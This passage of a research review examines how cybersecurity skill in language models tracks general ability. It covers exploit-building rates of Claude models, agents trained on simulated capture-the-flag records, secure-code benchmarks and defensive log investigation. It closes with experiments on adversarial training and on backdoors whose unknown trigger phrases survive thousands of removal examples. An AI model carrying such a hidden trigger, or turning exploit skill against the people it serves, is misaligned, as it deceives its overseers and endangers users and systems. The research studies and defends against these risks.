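Data quality mattered more than quantity. In RedSage, 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web text raised the base model's average score by 1.9 points, while a curated collection of less than a billion tokens raised it by 3.6. More than three quarters of the larger gain came from two of the nine tests, one of them CTIBench-RCM. Levi and colleagues found something similar with a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on their original questions and answers raised its average score by 3.4 points. When another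 model rewrote the answers in formats designed by security experts, with supporting material from web searches, the gain was 7.5 points.

CyberPal's gains are the largest, but four of its nine tests come from the IBM team's own earlier work. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the average gain was 17.6 points on those four and 7.8 on the other five. The four CyberPal models also gained less, 3 to 9 points, on the more realistic task of identifying an attacker's technique from a written threat report.

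### The cost to general ability

Further pretraining on security text slightly reduced general ability. Foundation-Sec-8B scored 59.3% on MMLU, compared with 61.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. RedSage's base model averaged 69.2% on six general tests, down from 70.9%, even though the team had mixed general educational text into the security corpus to prevent forgetting.

Suryanto and colleagues report that RedSage's later, instruction-tuned versions averaged 73% to 74% on general tests, compared with 66% for Qwen3-8B. This is weak evidence that security data improves general ability. The later training included a lot of general material, and Qwen3-8B was easy to beat because the team switched off its reasoning mode. Qwen3-8B scored 57% on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, while its base version had scored 80%.

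Levi and colleagues tested CyberPal only on security benchmarks, so nobody can tell from their results what the training cost elsewhere.

### Agents trained on generated records

None of those tests requires a model to hack anything. *Cyber-Zero* covers hacking, and shows how developers can make training data when real examples are scarce. Its researchers, mostly at Amazon, wanted records of agents solving capture-the-flag challenges, but organisers usually take the challenges offline after a contest, leaving only write-ups in which contestants explain their solutions.

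The team collected 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges and used two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 to simulate solving them. One copy played the contestant and was given only the challenge. The other was given the write-up and the hidden string, simulated the computer's responses, and could give short hints when the contestant got stuck. The team kept runs that reached the correct string and passed several other checks, and trained on 9,464 of them. No real programs ran, so some simulated responses may have been wrong.

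The trained models then attempted 323 real challenges from three benchmarks, with one attempt at each:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.3% | – |

Training on the records added 9 to 11 points at each model size, slightly more than the 8.7-point gap between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models without that training. Larger models gained as much as smaller ones, so in this test specialised data added to the benefit of size. The best model trained on the records still scored below two general models already on the market.

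Training on more challenges helped. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.4% of the beginners' tasks in InterCode-CTF without training, 58.2% after training on records from 10% of the challenges, and 73.6% after training on records from all of them. But the team generated three records per challenge, so ten times as many challenges also meant about ten times as many records, and the gain could come from variety, quantity or both.

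A second test kept the challenges fixed and changed only the number of records for each. Using three records instead of one raised the same model's score on university-level tasks from 5.7% to 9.9%. Several routes through the same problem evidently contain more useful information than one, though both scores are low and the difference is only about eight tasks.

Part of the improvement may come from learning to operate the agent software rather than learning to hack. The generated records used nearly the same format as the tests. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained for software engineering solved no challenges at first because it failed to follow basic instructions. After training on the records, it solved 16.7%, almost the same as a general model of its size after the same training.

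Cyber-Zero concludes from such failures that software-engineering skills don't transfer to security. The 32-billion-parameter software agent's result partly supports this, since it solved 12.7% of the challenges, compared with 23.2% for a general model of the same size and generation. However, both software agents had received narrow training that seems to have damaged their other abilities, so their results provide little evidence about models that improve at coding, reasoning and following instructions all at once, as frontier models do.

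### Where frontier models' skill comes from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They think the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

Claude Opus 4.6, from the previous generation, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody had reported, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It can't have memorised those from its training text, though it may have been trained on similar problems.

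Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, provides a better test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company states that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a further statement from Anthropic that it had intentionally avoided such training for the previous model, Opus 4.8, as well. The improvement from one to the other should therefore come mostly from general progress:

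| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, nine challenges: solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

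Opus 5 built working Firefox exploits six times as often as Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's account is accurate, general training alone can greatly increase even the most specialised hacking skill in the table. Anthropic also attributes Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill to general ability, but that weaker model produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges.

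The comparison with Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Opus 5 matched or beat it on many general tests and almost matched it at finding flaws, but was well behind at exploiting them. The two models may be nearly tied at finding flaws partly because the remaining targets are too hard for both. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's newsletter commentary on the system card, attributes part of the large gap in exploitation to the decision to avoid cyber training.

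That is plausible, but Mythos 5 may also be a larger model, or may have abilities that general benchmarks don't measure. Mythos Preview was already good at building exploits, and Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train that model for the skill either. That is a weaker claim than avoiding cyber training, though, because a developer could still include some security exercises in a broad mix of coding tasks.

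The gap also depends on the kind of attack. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly secured networks. Opus 5 completed one range, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a newer range with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. These ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model can get far by combining known weaknesses. That seems to require less specialised training than writing new exploits. However, Opus 5's lower score on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks, is evidence that the two skills can't be separated so clearly.

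### An attempt to hold cyber skill down

While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic also experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, according to the company's announcement (reproduced in the online post *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*). Anthropic wanted the model to improve in general but not at hacking.

The outcome fits that aim. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi describes Opus 4.7's cyber skill as similar to Opus 4.6's, while its general ability was higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports one example of the general progress, a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents.

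This is suggestive, but a controlled experiment would have compared Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way without the reduction. Without that comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the method suppressed a rise in cyber skill or whether this release improved in areas that don't help with hacking. Document reasoning, for example, has little to do with building exploits.

Even if the method worked, its effect may not last through later releases. Opus 4.6 almost never built Firefox exploits, but Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Avoiding cyber training did not stop the rise in Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Actively reducing a skill may work better than leaving out the training, but Anthropic has not published a comparison of the two.

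Safeguards, by contrast, restrict what users can do with a skill without removing it. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has fewer.

### How far the skills can be separated

Some security skills are easier to separate from general ability than others. Knowledge of a particular catalogue or product is the easiest, since a small model can learn it from a few billion tokens with little change in its other scores. Finding flaws in source code seems the hardest, because it requires the same understanding of programs as writing and repairing code. Exploit building is in between, because models improved steeply at it without deliberate training, yet models with similar general scores can differ a lot in how well they do it.

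Security skill therefore does not grow at a fixed rate relative to general ability. General training sets a baseline rate, which developers can raise by adding security data and perhaps lower by suppressing the skill. When Anthropic or another developer changes its policy, hacking scores could start rising faster or more slowly even if general progress stays the same.

Undisclosed training data makes it impossible to measure these effects in frontier models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the training data and methods of Opus 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic describes the data only as a mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

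A model can learn about security without deliberate cyber training. Public web pages include exploit write-ups like the ones behind Cyber-Zero. Ordinary programming exercises can involve tracking down memory errors, which is also a step in building many exploits. If a model that is already good at hacking generates some of the training data, its solutions to other problems may pass on part of that skill. Anthropic's statements rule out deliberate training on cyber tasks, but they don't give the amount of security material in Opus 5's training data.

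Researchers could measure the effect by training copies of a model on data that differs only in how much security text it contains, much as Hamidieh and colleagues varied the mixture of code and other sources. Post-training would also affect the result, so each copy would need the same reinforcement learning before testing on exploits.

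## Defensive work and secure code

Most of the results so far concern attack. Whether general progress improves security skill is more disputed for defensive work, especially writing secure code. A model can get much better at writing programs that work while those programs remain easy to attack.

### The gap between working code and secure code

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 short programming tasks in which a working solution can easily be unsafe. One task is to redirect a visitor to a web address that the visitor supplied, which is dangerous unless the program checks the address. The prompts never mention security. One set of tests checks that each program does its job, and another runs it on input designed to exploit the weakness.

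These tests give two versions of pass@k. For func@k, an attempt succeeds if the program works. For func-sec@k, the same program must also pass the security tests. The functionality-security gap is the difference:

gap = func@k − func-sec@k.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for one task, and 90 work but only 60 both work and pass the security tests, so a third of the working programs are insecure. With one attempt, the model has a 90% chance of writing a working program and a 60% chance of writing one that is also secure, a gap of 30 points. With ten attempts, the gap almost disappears because at least one of the ten programs will almost certainly work and be secure, but this helps developers only if they can tell which one it is.

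Older benchmarks such as CyberSecEval scan the source code for suspicious patterns instead of running it. Peng and colleagues found that CyberSecEval's scanner flagged fewer than a third of the benchmark's vulnerable samples (562 of 1,916). A program that does nothing can also score well on a scan, because it contains no flaws.

### Three releases of seven model families

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used the CWEval tasks to track the gap across releases. The study tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive flagships in each family and a smaller, cheaper model where the developer offered one. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800 in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python.

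In every family, the newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than the first. No family closed the gap, which ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with one attempt. The table shows how much the gap has changed since each family's first flagship, in percentage points. Changes in parentheses could be due to chance.

| Family (first and newest flagship) | One attempt, middle release | One attempt, newest | 50 attempts, middle release | 50 attempts, newest |
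|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −6.5 | (−2.7) | −11.4 | −10.7 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol) | −20.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| Qwen (Qwen 3 235B, Qwen 3.5 397B) | (+0.5) | −5.0 | +7.4 | (−3.3) |
| DeepSeek (V3, V4 Pro) | (−1.1) | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| Z.ai (GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2) | (−1.4) | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot (Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code) | (+0.5) | −3.7 | +3.6 | No significant change |
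| MiniMax (M2.1, M3) | (+1.0) | −5.6 | (−0.2) | −8.5 |

Among Google's models, the share of working programs that were insecure fell from 45% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 30% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google still appears to have made the least progress of the model families, partly because the gap between working programs and secure ones is measured in percentage points. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that worked and were secure rose from 38% to 66%, so the gap narrowed only from 31 points to 28.

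The totals also cover different lengths of time. OpenAI's gap fell 17.5 points in about 26 months, while MiniMax's fell 5.6 points in a little over five, so OpenAI's shrank more slowly per month. The smaller changes are uncertain because the study applied the usual 5% threshold to each of 28 comparisons, and one or two could pass by chance.

Two other things may exaggerate the improvement. The CWEval tasks are older than most of these models, so some developers may have trained on them. The first Google and OpenAI models also answered without reasoning, while the later ones reason first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size or training data.

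An earlier study on the same tasks, *Smarter, but Not Safer* by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, was more pessimistic. It followed four releases each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude Sonnet but not for Llama, the only open-weight family. Santos de Moura and colleagues found significant narrowing in all five of their open-weight families for at least one number of attempts, so Llama was evidently not representative of open-weight models in general. The two studies nearly agree on GPT, with the gap falling from 36 to 14 points in one and from 30 to 13 in the other.

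### Weaknesses that persist or come back

Almost every model, whatever its age or size, failed on two weaknesses: log injection and HTTP response splitting. In log injection, an attacker forges an extra entry in a program's log by putting a line break into a message. HTTP response splitting uses the same trick on the headers a web server sends. Removing line breaks from the input prevents both. GPT-5 did this in more than half of its working programs for HTTP response splitting, but the next OpenAI flagship lost part of that gain.

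Some newer models brought back a weakness that older ones had avoided. On a text-search task, the earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search, but the newest ones treated the user's search term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text to match. An attacker can then supply a pattern that takes enormous computing time to match. The newer code is more flexible but less safe, which may be a common side effect of greater programming ability.

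The security of working code varied greatly by programming language. C had the highest share of insecure working code for 27 of the 32 models. When a task required checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the signing algorithm. When a task required loading YAML data, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. None of the JavaScript ones were insecure, as the JavaScript library is safe by default. Several weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks, so these percentages reflect the tasks more than the languages.

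### Larger models write slightly safer code

Peng and colleagues compared larger and smaller models of the same generation, with one attempt per task:

| Model | Code that works | Code that works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 45% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 38% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 35% | 50% |
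| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 47% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 36% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 40% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 27% | 50% |

The larger model usually produced more code that was both working and secure, but mainly because more of its code worked. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B version, yet the insecure share of its working code was only 2 percentage points lower. In Google's newer releases, the insecure share of working code fell by 15 points.

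The newer study supports the same conclusion. Of 22 comparisons between a flagship and a cheaper model from the same family, 13 showed no significant difference in the gap, and the cheaper model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. In the remaining comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also came out six months later. A similar gap doesn't always mean similar quality. GLM 4.7 Flash had about the same gap as GLM 4.7 because its code worked less often and was secure less often, by about the same amount.

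### Knowing the fix and noticing the risk

One explanation for the gap is that models can already write secure code but don't unless asked. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the SoftQ scaling law) tested this with a method called BRACE in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, reads the task and lists the weaknesses a programmer might introduce. BRACE checks the list against a public catalogue and adds the catalogue's descriptions and remedies to the prompt. The model under test then writes the code, with no extra training.

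Larger models did not consistently write safer code on CyberNative, a set of tasks that tend to elicit vulnerable code. When the prompt only asked for secure code, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote safe C++ in 15% and 16% of cases, and both wrote safe Java in 51%. Gemma 3 12B wrote safe C++ more often than Gemma 3 4B (81% versus 16%) but safe Java less often (40% versus 47%). When the prompt named the likely weaknesses, the average across these four models and three languages rose from 34% to 91%.

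The CyberNative scores have serious limits. Some of its prompts explicitly ask for an unsafe function, so a model may fail by obeying. The scores come from a small classifier, which agreed with human labels on 84% of 142 generated programs, and nothing checks whether the code works. The CWEval tasks avoid these problems. With ten attempts, the shares of tasks solved were:

| Model | Working code, no security prompt | Working and secure, no security prompt | Working and secure, asked for secure code | Working and secure, weaknesses named |
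|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 44% | 57% | 66% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87% | 53% | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 93% | 71% | 87% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 39% | 49% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90% | 61% | 79% | 82% |

Size helps more consistently here, although the largest model in each family is also about a year newer than the others. Those two models got most of their benefit from a general request for secure code. Gemma 3 4B gained nothing from that request but 13 points when the prompt named the weaknesses. A set of even older models also gained little from a general request. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a one-sentence security instruction added about 4 points for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku with one attempt, added 1 point for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by almost 3 points.

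Xu and colleagues then tested which parts of the added text mattered. Replacing the chosen weaknesses with random ones from the same catalogue cut the share of safe code on CyberNative from 91% to 44%, so general security text was not enough. Giving only the names of the relevant weaknesses, without descriptions or remedies, still produced 88% safe code, so the models must have already learned most of the remedies.

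The models were much worse at identifying which fix a task needed. When a model had to review and repair its own draft, the safe share reached only 55%. In BRACE, Gemma 4 31B identifies the fix. It is larger than any of the four models in that experiment, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger model for this step.

Training can make a model look for security risks without being told to. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) picked about 1,300 ordinary Python problems in which a solution could be unsafe. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve the problems under instructions to list possible weaknesses and consider each one, then trained other models on its reasoning with those instructions removed. On CWEval, the share of QwQ 32B's code that was both secure and working rose from 48% to 62%. The whole process cost less than $100.

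The improvement carried over to languages and weaknesses that were missing from the training data. A version trained only on injection flaws also got better at avoiding memory errors, and the reverse was true too, which suggests that the models learned a general habit of checking for weaknesses more than a list of fixes. For QwQ 32B without this training, the prompt that worked best named the weaknesses each task involved. But training the model on reasoning produced with such a prompt worked much less well than the original training. The researchers think this is because the reasoning started from known weaknesses and no longer showed how to find them.

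Earlier attempts at security training were less effective than they had seemed. Peng and colleagues tested a version of CodeLlama 7B that its developers had fine-tuned for secure coding. On the CWEval tasks, fine-tuning reduced the share of working code from 31% to 15%, and the share of code that was both working and secure from 14% to 7%. The model had apparently learned to avoid security-sensitive code, a problem that did not show up when function and security were tested separately.

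The explanation is therefore right about short functions, although models find it harder to notice the risk than to fix it. It explains less of the problem in larger programs. On BaxBench, where a model has to write a complete server application, naming the weaknesses raised Gemma 4 31B's share of secure, working applications from 34% to 42%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 66% to 62%.

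### Finding vulnerabilities

It is disputed how much recent models have added to the search for flaws in existing code. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations. In April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, the count was 2.4 times its 2025 average, and in May it was 3.6 times that average.

Spending rose at the same time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered those organisations up to $100 million in credits for using its models. If an older model found one flaw for every $1,000 spent, an organisation that raised its budget from $10,000 to $36,000 would find 3.6 times as many flaws without a better model. To separate the effect of spending from the effect of a better model, someone would have to run an older model over the same code with the same budget. The organisations' counts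 don't include that comparison.

Two cases suggest that earlier models were already good at detecting vulnerabilities. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more or deeper problems than those tools.

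Neither case is conclusive. Recognising a flaw may be far easier than locating it in a large codebase. The curl result could mean that the earlier tools were as good as Mythos Preview, or that few flaws were left to find. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 crashed twice as many test programs as Opus 4.8, which suggests that models have continued to get better at finding flaws.

Epoch AI sees a clearer gain in telling real flaws from false ones. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better than earlier models, partly because it could build an exploit to confirm that a flaw was real. Skill at exploitation therefore also saves defenders time, since people have to check each report before fixing anything.

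### Whether defence gains less from extra spending

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer tested the same models on offense with Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and on defense with Boss of the SOC (BOTS). BOTS is a public contest from the software company Splunk in which investigators search system logs to reconstruct a website defacement and a ransomware attack. It has 31 scored questions worth 10,300 points, and investigators lose points for using hints.

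To measure the effect of money, the researchers replayed finished runs and counted only the successes that had cost at most $0.80 per task, then compared these with the full runs, which could cost up to $2.10. They concluded that extra spending helps offence more. But several of the scores were close to the maximum, where little improvement is possible, so the last two columns show how much of the remaining shortfall the extra money removed:

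| Model | Cybench | BOTS | Shortfall removed, Cybench | Shortfall removed, BOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% | 42% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% | 29% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% | 43% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 had already earned 91% of the defensive points at the lower budget, so it had little room to improve, which explains much of the difference. GPT-5.5 shows the reverse pattern. It was near the maximum score on Cybench and gained more points on defence, but it gained about the same share of the points it had been missing on each.

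DeepSeek V4 Flash does not fit the ceiling explanation. It stayed at 73%, well short of the maximum, and a separate run with a $4.20 limit reached only 73.9%. It also made about seven times as many tool calls as Opus 4.8, which scored much higher. According to the researchers, extra money on BOTS often pays for more searches after the model has already overlooked the crucial evidence, while on Cybench it pays for fresh attempts. A message cap may also have hurt the model, since it cut off 14 of the 93 runs at the higher limit.

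The BOTS scores have other problems that could reduce the measured effect of spending. The contest has been public since 2017, and several models seem to remember it. Given the questions without the logs, GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50%. A larger budget can't improve an answer the model already remembers. Scores also changed a lot between runs. When the researchers retested three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, after OpenAI had verified their account, the defensive scores fell by 12 to 14 points, more than any gain from extra spending on BOTS.

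Refusals distort the comparison between offence and defence even more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9% on Cybench before the verification, when it refused 106 of 117 attempts, and 87% afterwards. Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt and scored zero, but earned 88% of the points on BOTS.

The results for one of the three models therefore support the claim that defence gains less from extra spending. A proper test would need a private investigation that no model has seen, with questions hard enough that the best models still fail many of them.

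### Resistance to attack

A model used for defense must also withstand attacks on itself. Developers can train for this by repeatedly attacking the model and adding the successful attacks, paired with the right answers, to its training data. In a preregistered analysis, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found that the compute needed to train a spam filter this way grew roughly as N^0.6.

The data came from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which trained Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to classify text. The attack, GCG, searches for a string of tokens that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. A model met the target once the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time and accuracy on normal text was within 2 points of its starting value.

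For the spam filter, the main task, the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. The estimated exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, but one of these estimates was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The exponent may be too low because the smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably raised their cost. Among the four smallest models, which all followed the same schedule, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to confirm anything.

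The law also assumes that the attacker's effort is fixed, but real attackers can increase theirs too. In the original experiments, extra attack compute generally helped less against larger models on four of the six tasks, while model size made almost no difference on the other two. Attacks still scaled faster than adversarial training did.

Defence also depended on anticipating the right attack. When the models trained against a weaker attack that tried random tokens, none met the target against GCG, which still succeeded at least 15% of the time. A second experiment in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase, in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size when the defender knew the trigger, but otherwise the backdoor survived 4,096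 examples in four of the five models, including the two largest.
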